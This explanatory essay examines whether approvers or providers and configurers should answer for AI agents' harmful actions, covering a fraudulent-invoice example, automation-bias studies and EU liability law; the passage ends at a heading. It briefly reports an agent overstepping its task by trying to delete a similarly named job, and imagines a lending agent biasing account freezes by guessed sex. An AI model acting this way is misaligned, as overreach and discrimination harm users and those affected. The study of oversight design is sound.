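# Who should be accountable for AI agents: those who design and configure them or those who approve each action

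## How agents get permission to act and who could answer for them

An AI agent is a computer system that plans and carries out actions through software tools, with little or no step-by-step instruction. Unlike a chatbot, which writes replies for someone to read, an agent can send an email, delete a file or pay a bill. Companies already use agents to write software, answer customers and process accounts. Sooner or later an agent does something costly that nobody wanted, and then someone has to explain what happened and someone has to bear the loss.

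PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out that under existing US law, an AI agent cannot carry legal responsibility for the payments it makes. The people and companies who could answer for an agent are those who approve its individual actions, those who built it or set its limits, and those who run the organisation that uses it.

How much the people who could answer for an agent can do about a bad action depends on two properties of the agent. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a set of recommendations from Singapore's regulator for information technology and media, distinguishes the range of actions open to the agent from its freedom to decide how to reach a goal. The range of actions depends on the agent's tools and its permissions for them, and the freedom depends on its instructions and how often a person steps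 in. An agent that can move money can do damage even under strict instructions, whereas freedom to plan lets an agent do little damage if it can only read files.

### An invoice agent, step by step

Software companies sell agents that help businesses pay suppliers. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes a cautious one. It monitors a mailbox for PDF invoices, extracts the amounts and line items, and searches the company's records for the supplier, first by registration number, then by name and address, then with an AI search through past transactions. It suggests how to book each line and prepares a draft, which a person must approve before it becomes an invoice in the accounts. Ramp, an American payment software company, goes further for some bills. Its system creates a virtual card for the exact amount, enters the card details on the supplier's payment page on the due date, and then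 matches the transaction to the bill.

Suppose a furniture maker uses an agent to read invoices, match them to purchase orders and pay them. A fraudster breaks into a regular supplier's email and sends the furniture maker an invoice for €38,000 of timber, using the supplier's name and a genuine order number. Only the bank account is new. The agent finds the matching order and asks for approval, an accounts clerk approves, and the money goes to the fraudster. The furniture maker probably still owes the real supplier.

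Several people had shaped that payment before the clerk saw it. First came the provider, the company that builds the agent and puts it on the market. The provider chose the model and wrote the tools, including the one that sends money. It also decided what an approver would see on the screen and what the agent would record. (It may well have bought the model from yet another company; IMDA draws a chain that runs from model developers through platform and system providers to the organisation that uses the agent.)

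The furniture maker is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent. Its officers, the members of its management body, approved a risk policy that let the agent make payments of up to €50,000 with one person's approval. IMDA gives boards and senior executives decisions of this kind, such as what the organisation may use agents for, what data the agents may access, and how staff should escalate problems.

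Within that policy, a configurer in the finance department set up the agent and fixed its permission scope, meaning the accounts, data, tools and sums of money it can reach. The configurer's job includes giving the agent its own identity. Many people instead give an agent their own login. *Back to the Future*, from the US standards institute NIST, warns that this leaves gaps in accountability because nobody can then tell the agent's actions from its owner's.

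The configurer also wrote standing rules, which allow a kind of action in advance, forbid it, or send it to a person. The furniture maker's agent pays matched invoices under €2,000 without asking, refuses suppliers not on the company's list, and sends the rest to the clerk. Commercial products have more rules. Ramp's system can turn a draft into a bill automatically unless the supplier has little history, the bill looks like a duplicate, or a fraud warning is still open. Bills created automatically still go to the usual approvers.

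The clerk is the approver, the person who allows or refuses a single proposed action. The request on the clerk's screen, called a permission prompt, showed the supplier's name, the amount, the order number and a note that the order matched, but not that the bank account had changed. IMDA advises companies to keep such requests short and to make the risk plain. This one was short, but it did not make the risk plain.

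The audit log comes last. It records what the agent did, on whose instruction and under which permissions. A configurer who reads it regularly can tighten the rules before anything goes badly wrong. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, lets an agent close simple IT requests without an engineer and has a reviewer check a sample of them every two weeks. The log also becomes evidence after a loss. If a transaction leads to a dispute, records from Google's protocol for agents' payments can show what information each party had in front of it, according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). Fortune adds that this doesn't help when an agent buys something its owner never approved. In the furniture maker's case, such a record would prove what the clerk saw, but it would not bring the money back or settle whether the clerk should have seen more.

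The provider and the configurer are both designers. Together they decide the agent architecture, which is the arrangement of model, tools, permission scope, automatic checks, approvals and logs. Their powers are quite different. A provider's choice affects every customer, but the provider does not know that this timber supplier has used the same bank for ten years. The configurer knows that, or could find out, but can only use the settings the provider supplied.

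In Microsoft's Payables Agent, the provider's and the customer's choices together determine what the agent can do. By default, the agent has only the permissions it needs to process invoices. According to Microsoft's *Set up Payables Agent*, customers cannot edit this set, but they can copy it, change the copy and attach that to the agent along with any other permissions. Because a customer can widen the agent's access in this way, a rule that blamed "the designer" would not settle which company had to pay. The product also separates configuring from approving. Users with the "Can configure" box ticked can change the agent's settings, while other users can only work with its tasks, for instance by reviewing and confirming its steps. In a small firm one person may do both, and a company that builds its own agent is both provider and deployer.

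### Four ways to govern an action

Four basic methods can keep an agent from doing the wrong thing: asking a person, applying a standing rule, having a second model check the action, and making the action impossible. Most products combine them. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has used all four, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* compares them in some detail.

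For a long time, Claude Code asked a person by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Asking is useful because people know things no system has on record. The clerk might remember that the timber supplier said nothing about a new bank on a phone call. But people who answer many prompts scrutinise each one less, which is known as approval fatigue. NIST staff compare it to an attack in which criminals send login requests to a victim's phone until the victim taps "approve" to make them stop.

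A standing rule takes nobody's time when an invoice arrives, and it applies the same way at any hour. IMDA describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, which can read files freely but needs approval for edits in each new session. Lists set which outside tools it can use freely, which it must ask about and which it cannot use. But a rule covers only what its author foresaw. The furniture maker had a rule against unknown suppliers, so the fraudster got around it by using a known one. People also tend to loosen rules for convenience. Anthropic found that many users had allowed whole classes of commands broad enough to run nearly anything, so its newer mode sets those permissions aside.

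That newer mode replaces the approver with a second model. A fast filter checks each proposed action that the standing rules have not already cleared, and it is set to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews it again with more careful reasoning. The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. A person takes over after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the switch for individual and team plans in August 2026, after tests in which the check stopped more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

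This check is mainly meant to catch overreach, an action that goes beyond the task the agent was given. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though that job could have belonged to someone else. The timber invoice is a different kind of failure, because the agent did what the furniture maker wanted it to do with a matching invoice, and an outsider exploited that. A second model could still help if the provider gave it the supplier's past payments and it detected the new account number.

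The remaining method is to put the action out of the agent's reach. A sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, limits the programs and files an agent can reach, and narrow credentials limit its access to money and data. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources issues the agent a digital credential that lists the employee records it may use and sets a ceiling for the bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that fall outside it. IMDA prefers limits like this to written instructions, and says a company should remove a tool from an agent's reach rather than tell the agent not to use it.

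Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A limit also has to restrict the right thing. The furniture maker's €50,000 ceiling did not block the payment of a €38,000 invoice, but a credential that worked only for bank accounts on a verified list would have. The fraudster would then have to target whoever keeps the list, leaving one place to guard instead of hundreds of invoices.

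The choice of method also determines who decides whether the agent may act. With a permission prompt, the approver decides after the invoice arrives. With a rule, a checking model or a narrow credential, a provider or configurer has made most of the decision weeks or months earlier, without seeing the invoice.

### What it means to answer for a payment

People use "responsible" in at least three senses. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame, which depends on what they knew and could have done. Accountability is the obligation to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences, such as an employer, a regulator or a company's shareholders. Legal liability is narrower. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, defines it as legal responsibility for acts or omissions that harm others, often with a duty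 to compensate them.

One of the three often applies without the others. The clerk might lose the job over the timber invoice without any court ordering the clerk to repay €38,000. A company can owe compensation for an employee's mistake even when no director did anything blameworthy, which lawyers call vicarious liability. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, consider extending it to AI agents, so that the person or company that delegates a task would answer for the agent much as an employer does for staff. They also stress that today's agents do not meet all the conditions of an ordinary agency relationship, including the agent's consent.

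Most liability for accidents rests on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The harm must have been foreseeable, and the injured party normally has to prove that the other side's carelessness caused it. In the furniture maker's case, a court could examine the conduct of nearly everyone involved. It could ask whether a careful clerk would have phoned the supplier, whether a careful configurer would have let a changed bank account through on one approval, and whether a careful provider would have left the change off the screen. Gabison and Xian add that a company that delegates work to an agent can be at fault for choosing the agent without proper checks or for failing to supervise it.

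Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable even if it took care, so the injured party does not have to show that it could have done better. This matters when the evidence is inside the defendant's own software. In US law, strict liability applies mainly to products with defects in their manufacture, design or warnings. For design defects, it overlaps with much of negligence because courts may compare the product with alternative designs, as Gabison and Xian note.

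Either way, someone has to connect the harm to a particular party. When several companies contributed a model, a tool, an interface and a configuration, it is hard to prove that any one contribution caused the harm. Interface calls this the "many hands" problem. Provider and deployer can divide the risk by contract, and IMDA advises deployers to make the division clear. But Interface warns that the weaker party in these negotiations, often the deployer, tends to end up with an unfair share.

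Negligence and strict liability apply after harm has occurred, but a law can also require a provider to test its agent, keep logs or obtain permission to sell it beforehand. A regulator can then punish a breach even if no one has been harmed. Interface proposes combining the two approaches, with mandatory logging of agents' decisions and insurance that pays victims quickly, then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. Liability also influences conduct before harm occurs, because a company that expects to pay for fraud has a reason to prevent it. That reason is weak if victims cannot trace their losses or the company cannot pay. Rules that apply in advance don't depend on either condition, but they need a regulator who knows what a safe agent looks like, and agents change from month to month.

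The law has not yet settled who is responsible in the furniture maker's situation. In December 2026, RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a British security think tank, still treated as unsettled who should bear the loss when a fraudster tricks an AI agent into paying. The clerk could have phoned to check the invoice, the configurer could have set up a list of verified accounts, the provider could have added a warning about the new account number, and the officers could have required a second signature for large sums. Who should answer for it when the agent pays a fraudulent invoice that someone approved, and which answer makes the next agent safer?

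## The case for holding approvers accountable

The most direct answer is to hold the accounts clerk accountable for the €38,000 payment. The clerk had this invoice on the screen, could have refused it, and approved it, while everyone else who shaped the payment made decisions about payments in general.

One reason to hold the clerk who approves an agent's payments accountable is that the clerk knows things about the supplier that the agent does not. Unlike a standing rule, the clerk can also act on a vague suspicion by holding a payment and making a phone call. The clerk is easy to identify too, because the audit log shows who approved the payment and when, however many companies contributed to the agent.

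Accountability also gives people a reason to read what they approve, because they expect to have to explain their decisions. Reading an invoice properly takes effort, and the clerk makes that effort while the employer gets the benefit. If a careless approval has no consequences, a busy clerk will spend the time elsewhere. The moral argument is that "the agent proposed it" should not work as an excuse. Otherwise, an organisation could get rid of an awkward responsibility by sending the decision through software and having someone click to approve it.

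In this form the position is mostly about accountability and not legal liability, so it does not require the clerk to find €38,000.

### Rules that already rely on a person's approval

The EU's AI Act, probably the best-known law on human oversight, demands less of the approver than its reputation suggests. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit assessment and policing. The European Commission's *Article 14* page shows that the duty falls on the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine recommends.

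According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system may present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, after late technical standards and slow national preparations had made compliance harder than lawmakers expected. The National Law Review reports that the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the obligations start on 2 August 2028, according to *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

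Both articles put their duties on companies, and neither makes the overseer personally answerable. Article 14 requires confirmation of each decision only for remote biometric identification systems. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The furniture maker's invoice agent is probably not a high-risk system. So the Act supports the idea that a capable person should be able to say no, but not that this person should take the blame.

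Payment law goes further by making a customer's approval decide who bears a loss. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer has no such right if they authorised the payment. For online payments, the bank generally has to tie the approval code to one amount and one payee, so that a code for a €50 purchase cannot be used to send €38,000 to somebody else. The clerk's approval would probably count as the furniture maker's own, so the company would bear the loss. Britain has moved away from treating approval as decisive. Since October 2024, banks there have had to reimburse most consumers and very small firms that a fraudster tricks into authorising a transfer, up to £85,000 per claim.

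Professional duties provide the clearest example. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline in New York over a knee injury. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research, and the court filing cited decisions that did not exist. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed it without reading any of them. When the airline's lawyers and then the judge could not find the decisions, the two lawyers filed purported texts of them, which also came from ChatGPT. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to their client and to the real judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but faulted the lawyers for vouching for something they had not checked and then standing by it.

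LoDuca resembles the clerk because he approved work that somebody else had produced with a machine, but he was in a much better position to check it. A lawyer can look up a case in minutes, he did not have hundreds of filings a day to review, and lawyers had a duty to stand behind their signatures long before ChatGPT. Courts have still kept finding invented citations in lawyers' filings since his well-publicised sanction.

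### Does having to answer make people check?

Psychologists have tested the claim about incentives, mostly in simulated cockpits. They distinguish omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the automated aid didn't flag it, from commission errors, where a person follows the aid's bad advice without checking it against better information or despite that information.

A report for NASA by Skitka, in *Automation*, shows how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce, and how often they follow its wrong advice. Eighty students did a computer task modelled on flying, in which they kept a marker on a moving target, reported waypoints and watched gauges. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses, and they knew that the aid could fail but the gauges never did. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to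 announce, compared with 0.18 for students who had no aid. They also followed the aid's advice an average of 3.92 of the six times it was wrong. The aid still improved performance over the whole task, which is presumably why people come to trust such aids.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then tested whether accountability would reduce these errors. Students worked on a simulated flight task with an imperfect aid. Those held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias than those who were not accountable. What people are accountable for seems to matter, because a clerk who has to explain why the invoice queue was not empty by five o'clock is also accountable but has a reason to read each invoice less carefully.

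The result did not fully carry over to professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made airline pilots accountable in a similar way, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. It is also possible that most pilots already felt accountable, so the experiment added little.

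Later experiments are small. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) gave 52 students a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference vanished among students who were held accountable. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) told half of 40 participants to expect an interview after a computer game. They played differently from the others, though Wilkins calls the results inconclusive. He also notes that in earlier research the experimenter was present as an authority figure, and that nobody knows how long the effect of accountability lasts. The unknown duration is the more worrying gap for people who answer permission prompts all year.

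Other evidence is consistent with the idea that people review AI output better when they have an incentive to, but does not prove it. In *Raising the Stakes* (2024), performance pressure improved the decisions people made with AI advice. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that much of the evidence for automation bias came from online workers doing tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. Studies that gave experts tasks from their own field found weaker bias or none. The survey suggests that the lack of an incentive to review explains much of the difference, but experts also know more, so these studies cannot separate the effect of incentives from that of knowledge.

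Accountability can also make judgement worse. Lerner (2003) reviewed the wider psychological research and proposed a framework for when it does so, when it reduces bias and when it has no effect. According to an earlier review that Wilkins cites, accountability helps most when people learn, before they decide, that they will have to justify themselves to someone whose views they do not know. An accounts clerk usually knows what the boss wants, so accountability may help less in that job. A closer test may come from *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a preregistered experiment that varies people's accountability for an AI tool's forecasting errors, but it runs until December 2027.

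On balance, the evidence modestly supports holding people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions. It comes mainly from experiments with students in short sessions, none of which measured how many harmful agent actions an approver stops.

### What happens to the sense of responsibility

An employer can make someone accountable on paper without that person feeling responsible. *Check the box!*, an article about software for selecting job applicants, gives one possible reason: people who share a task with an automated system may unconsciously hand over part of their responsibility to it, as they do with co-workers.

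In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a support system narrows the overseer's choices. Each of 274 participants watched ten short flights of a simulated delivery drone. When a flight became critical, they had up to seven seconds to choose among six actions or reject them all. The system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one, depending on the group. The correct action was always available until the final flight, in which every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they and others were.

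People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the other groups did. They also felt that they had known less and contributed less to the outcome. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change between groups either, so people who felt less responsible did not shift that responsibility to the company that built the system. Yet the group with one action made the most accurate decisions and kept the drone safest.

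A permission prompt looks a lot like that group's screen, with one proposed action and a way to decline. Participants in all groups could decline, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues think this was probably because declining could not save the drone. For the clerk, refusing is a real option if it means holding the invoice, phoning the supplier and paying tomorrow, but hardly one if the invoice just comes back an hour later with a complaint from the purchasing department. The study's participants were novices with nothing at stake, and it measured how responsible they felt, so it cannot show whether people who feel less responsible also check less carefully.

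### The moral crumple zone

The main objection is that the approver is often just the nearest person when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) called this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

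One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many accounts blamed on the operators. A light on their panel had gone out when the control system signalled a valve to close, but the valve had stuck open, and the panel had no direct indicator of its position. The clerk's screen similarly left out the new bank account.

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin treats a safety driver's distraction before a fatal 2018 crash in Arizona as an example of how attention fades when people passively watch a machine that nearly always works. The driver was streaming a television show when a self-driving Uber failed to classify a pedestrian correctly and killed her. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and Uber reached a civil settlement with the pedestrian's family. The driver still bears some blame, since streaming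 a show goes well beyond a lapse of attention. But an employer that has people watch a mostly reliable machine for hours can predict that some of them will stop watching.

Faas and colleagues set out two conditions that philosophers commonly use to decide whether blame is fair. The control condition requires that the person's conduct contributed to the harm, and the knowledge condition requires that the person understood enough about the situation. The clerk meets the first, because a refusal would have stopped the payment. The second is harder to judge, because the clerk did not know that the account was new, but ignorance excuses only people who could not reasonably have found out. Some blame seems fair if the clerk had a quiet afternoon and could have compared the account numbers with two clicks, but it seems much less fair if the comparison required a different system and forty other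 invoices were waiting.

An approver cannot see some harms, however carefully they read each proposal. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) imagine a lender's agent that proposes account freezes and other measures against borrowers, with one person reviewing about 300 proposals a day. The agent guesses borrowers' sex from their names. In the book's simulated log, it proposes adverse action about six percentage points more often for borrowers it guesses are women than for those it guesses are men, at the same level of risk. Each proposal might look reasonable on its own, and finding the pattern would require examining thousands of them together, which is not the reviewer's job.

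Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that oversight is a safeguard, and that using it does not shift accountability away from the organisation. EU data protection law, for instance, makes the organisation that controls the processing of personal data responsible for compliance, regardless of who approved the action. On this view, if a lender's reviewer approves nearly everything, that is evidence that the lender designed its oversight badly. They offer this as a proposition, since no court has yet divided responsibility between an agent's principal and its reviewer.

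The argument shows that a company cannot use the approval as its own defence, but the approver can still be held accountable. Holding one party accountable does not make another less accountable. The lender can answer to its borrowers for the frozen accounts while the reviewer answers to the lender for approving a freeze that was obviously wrong.

### What fair accountability would demand

A defender of approver accountability can accept most of these objections and reply that they describe badly run oversight. Employers can give approvers the time, information and authority to do the job properly, and it is then fair to hold approvers accountable. This is a good reply, but providing those conditions is expensive for employers.

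Someone who reviews 300 proposals in an eight-hour day without a break has 96 seconds for each. A five-minute phone call about each one would take 25 hours. To make time for those calls, the employer must either hire several more reviewers or send far fewer proposals to a person and let the configurer's standing rules determine what happens to the rest.

Approvers need to see whatever would change a careful person's mind. For the timber invoice, that was the new account number, next to the one the supplier had used for ten years. More explanation doesn't always help, since *Raising the Stakes* also found that explanations could increase overreliance on AI advice. It may help more to change when approvers see the advice. Htin gives the example of a judge who must enter reasons for a sentence before seeing a computer's risk score. Darapaneni and colleagues also suggest requiring approvers to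 document their reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and checking a sample of approvals for rubber-stamping. Adding a second approver may not help, since Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000) that two-person crews made automation bias errors about as often as people working alone.

To have authority, approvers need protection and training as well as a "refuse" button. Darapaneni and colleagues say that overriding the system must not harm an approver's career, which rules out judging approvers mainly on how fast they work. Htin writes that social workers who use predictive software in child welfare can be blamed either way, for ignoring the data if they override it and a tragedy follows, or for bias if they follow it and it discriminates. Htin would also have deployers train people on cases in which the system is wrong, and would treat a failure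 to do so as negligence.

Someone then has to check that all this works. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that it proves oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether overseers are effective. The furniture maker could run a cheap experiment each month by putting a fake invoice with a changed account through the system and recording what the clerk does.

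Even under generous conditions, individual approval will not suit every agent. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles dozens of a researcher's messages an hour. If she reviewed each action properly, she would lose the time she had hoped to save. Individual approval works best for actions that are rare, large and hard to reverse, such as a €38,000 payment to a new account. But the clerk cannot create the conditions for a careful decision. The provider decides whether the screen can flag a changed account, and the employer decides how many invoices the clerk must approve in a day and what happens when the clerk holds one back.

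## The case for product liability

If the clerk can judge only what appears on the screen, there is a good case for making the provider, which designed the screen, pay for the harm that a defective agent causes, no matter who clicked "approve". The law already makes manufacturers of kettles and cars strictly liable for defects, so someone whose kettle explodes does not have to show that anyone at the factory was careless.

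Supporters would treat agents the same way because the provider has the test results and the complaints from other customers, while the injured person may not even know that an agent was involved. The provider can also fix a bad screen for all customers at once, whereas thousands of clerks would each have to learn to work around it.

A provider would have to pay only for harm caused by a defect. Much therefore depends on what counts as a defect in software that chooses its own steps.

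### How the European Union's new rules work

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) puts much of this view into law. It replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Agents already on sale by then stay under the old rules unless they are changed enough to count legally as new products.

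Lawyers used to dispute whether software was a product, according to *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian businesses (Januschewsky, 2026). The Directive now lists software as one. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, mention AI systems by name and treat software as a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud (European Union, 2024). Information is not a product, though, so the rules probably fit an agent that deletes files better than a chatbot that gives bad advice.

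The manufacturer is whoever develops the product, has someone else design or make it, or sells it under their own name. For an agent, this will usually be the provider. If the provider built a defective model from another company into its agent, the injured person can claim the full amount from either company. The model developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the finished agent or from the provider's instructions. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative is also liable.

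People who develop a product for their own use also count as manufacturers. The Directive applies when a product reaches the market, but also when someone first uses it in the course of commercial activity. Januschewsky, who builds software with Claude Code, assumes that tools nobody else uses fall outside the rules because they never reach the market, but that may not be true for a business. If the furniture maker built an agent to run its saws and the agent injured a visitor, the furniture maker could be liable as the manufacturer.

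A company can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying somebody else's agent outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplying it or putting it into service. Where product safety rules don't define "substantial", the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and must create a new hazard, change the existing one or increase the risk. Raising the furniture maker's automatic payment limit from €2,000 to €5,000, using a setting the provider supplied, would be unlikely to qualify. Connecting the invoice agent to the controls of a wood-drying kiln probably would.

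Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public at large, rather than the particular victim, is entitled to expect. A court considers all the circumstances, including the product's design and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, and the effects of other products that people are likely to connect to it. A product is not defective merely because a better version comes out later.

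According to the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a lapse of concentration by someone operating a machine. Neither passage mentions permission prompts, but approval fatigue seems to be such a lapse, and providers know about it. A provider whose agent can wipe a disk after one click, with no backup and no way to undo it, would struggle to argue that it expected every user to read every prompt.

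Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. That makes sense for a kettle, which the manufacturer no longer controls once it is sold. But the provider of an agent may update it for years, and the agent counts as within the provider's control for as long as the provider can supply updates. During that time, the provider cannot use this defence for defects caused by its software or updates, or by the lack of an update needed to keep the agent safe. The provider is not liable for the lack of a safety update, however, if it supplied one and the owner didn't install it. Courts must also consider how any ability to learn after the sale affects the agent's safety.

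An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which could be hopeless without the provider's records. So a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can make the provider present the material in an understandable form, which matters when the raw evidence is several hundred thousand lines of log. Only the defendant has to disclose under this rule, so if the deployer keeps the audit log and the claimant has sued only the provider, national rules determine whether the claimant can get it.

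If a provider fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that its agent was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the agent broke mandatory rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage.

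Some cases will still be too technical for an ordinary claimant to prove, even after disclosure. If the difficulty is excessive, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The recitals give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works internally. The provider can rebut all these presumptions, so the claimant's burden is lighter but does not shift entirely to the provider.

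Terms of service cannot take these rights away from the injured person, and national law cannot cap the compensation. But a provider may try to make business customers reimburse it for what it pays to victims. Interface's warning about weak bargaining positions applies here too, because a small deployer could have to pay for a defect it could not fix.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass the national laws that put the directive into effect. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm survey from late summer, listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve other states had drafts, and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

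Germany has since finished too, bringing the total to at least four countries. Its parliament passed the new law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but the parliament's website still showed no government bill five days before the deadline.

An injured person's case can be weaker if a member state is late in adopting the Directive into national law. People generally cannot rely on a directive itself when they sue a private company, so courts in that state have to apply the old national law, reading it in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allows.

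### What an approval changes

The Directive covers deleted family photographs, so they are a better test of these rules than the timber invoice. Suppose a phone repair shop uses an agent to copy customers' files to new phones. The agent confuses two phones and proposes to wipe the one holding the only copy of a customer's photographs. The permission prompt shows a device number but not that there is no backup. A technician approves, and a data-recovery firm charges the customer €900 to get the pictures back.

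In the customer's dispute with the provider, the technician is a third party. Under Article 13 of the Directive, a third party's act or omission does not reduce the manufacturer's liability when a defect also caused the damage. So if the agent was defective, the customer can claim the whole €900 from the provider, however careless the technician was. Under the recitals, the same rule applies when a criminal exploits a security flaw in a product.

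The customer might instead run the same agent at home and approve the same step herself. A court may then reduce or remove the provider's liability if the damage was partly her own fault or the fault of someone she is responsible for, possibly including her child. But approving a step is not automatically a fault. She may have had no reason to suspect anything if the prompt showed only a device number, whereas a court might cut her compensation heavily if the prompt made clear that the only copy of 6,000 photographs would be permanently lost.

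A prompt that clear could also help the provider earlier, when the court decides whether the agent was defective. The court might find that an agent that gave such a warning and waited for an answer was as safe as the public could expect, and so not defective. The claim would then fail in the repair shop case too. The Directive gives providers a reason to write better prompts, but less reason to add prompts merely so that someone else has approved the action.

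The technician's mistake may still matter after the customer has received her €900, because national law can allow the provider to recover part of the money from the repair shop. The customer could also have sued the shop for negligence.

### Losses that fall outside the Directive

The furniture maker could not use these rules to recover its €38,000, because only natural persons are entitled to compensation and it is a company. A self-employed carpenter who lost business money in the same way could not recover it either, because the Directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. The recitals also exclude pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss that does not result from an injury or from damage to property or data. So even a consumer whose shopping agent pays a fraudster probably has no claim.

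The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to property other than the defective product. Januschewsky notes that the old €500 deductible for property damage has gone. The Directive covers lost or corrupted data only if the owner does not use them for work. If a defective agent ruins a laptop that its owner uses both privately and professionally, the owner can therefore claim for the laptop but not for the files used for both. An owner who can restore the files free from a backup may have no financial loss to claim anyway.

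Privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves either. The borrowers in Darapaneni and colleagues' example of a biased lending agent would have to rely on other laws.

This leaves out much of what office agents get wrong, such as paying the wrong person or deleting a company's records. The Directive is much better suited to agents that control cars, heating systems or household robots. Anyone who wants providers to pay for office agents' mistakes has to argue for a broader law.

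Product liability mostly does not cover configurers either. A configurer who picks bad settings from the options the provider offers has probably not substantially modified the agent, so the victim would have to show negligence under national law. Even a company that has substantially modified the agent can avoid liability by proving that the defect was related to a part it did not change.

Connections to other software are harder to classify. According to the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, so a customer's connection may be outside the provider's control. But if the provider foresaw the connection in its risk assessment, the customer does not become a manufacturer under the Directive's default test. The victim would then have to show that the agent was defective, given the products that people could be expected to connect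 to it.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a broader companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on somebody's fault. It would have applied to any type of damage that national law compensates. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that the fault caused what the AI system did. The furniture maker could have used the law but would still have had to prove that someone was at fault. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

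### Design defects in American law

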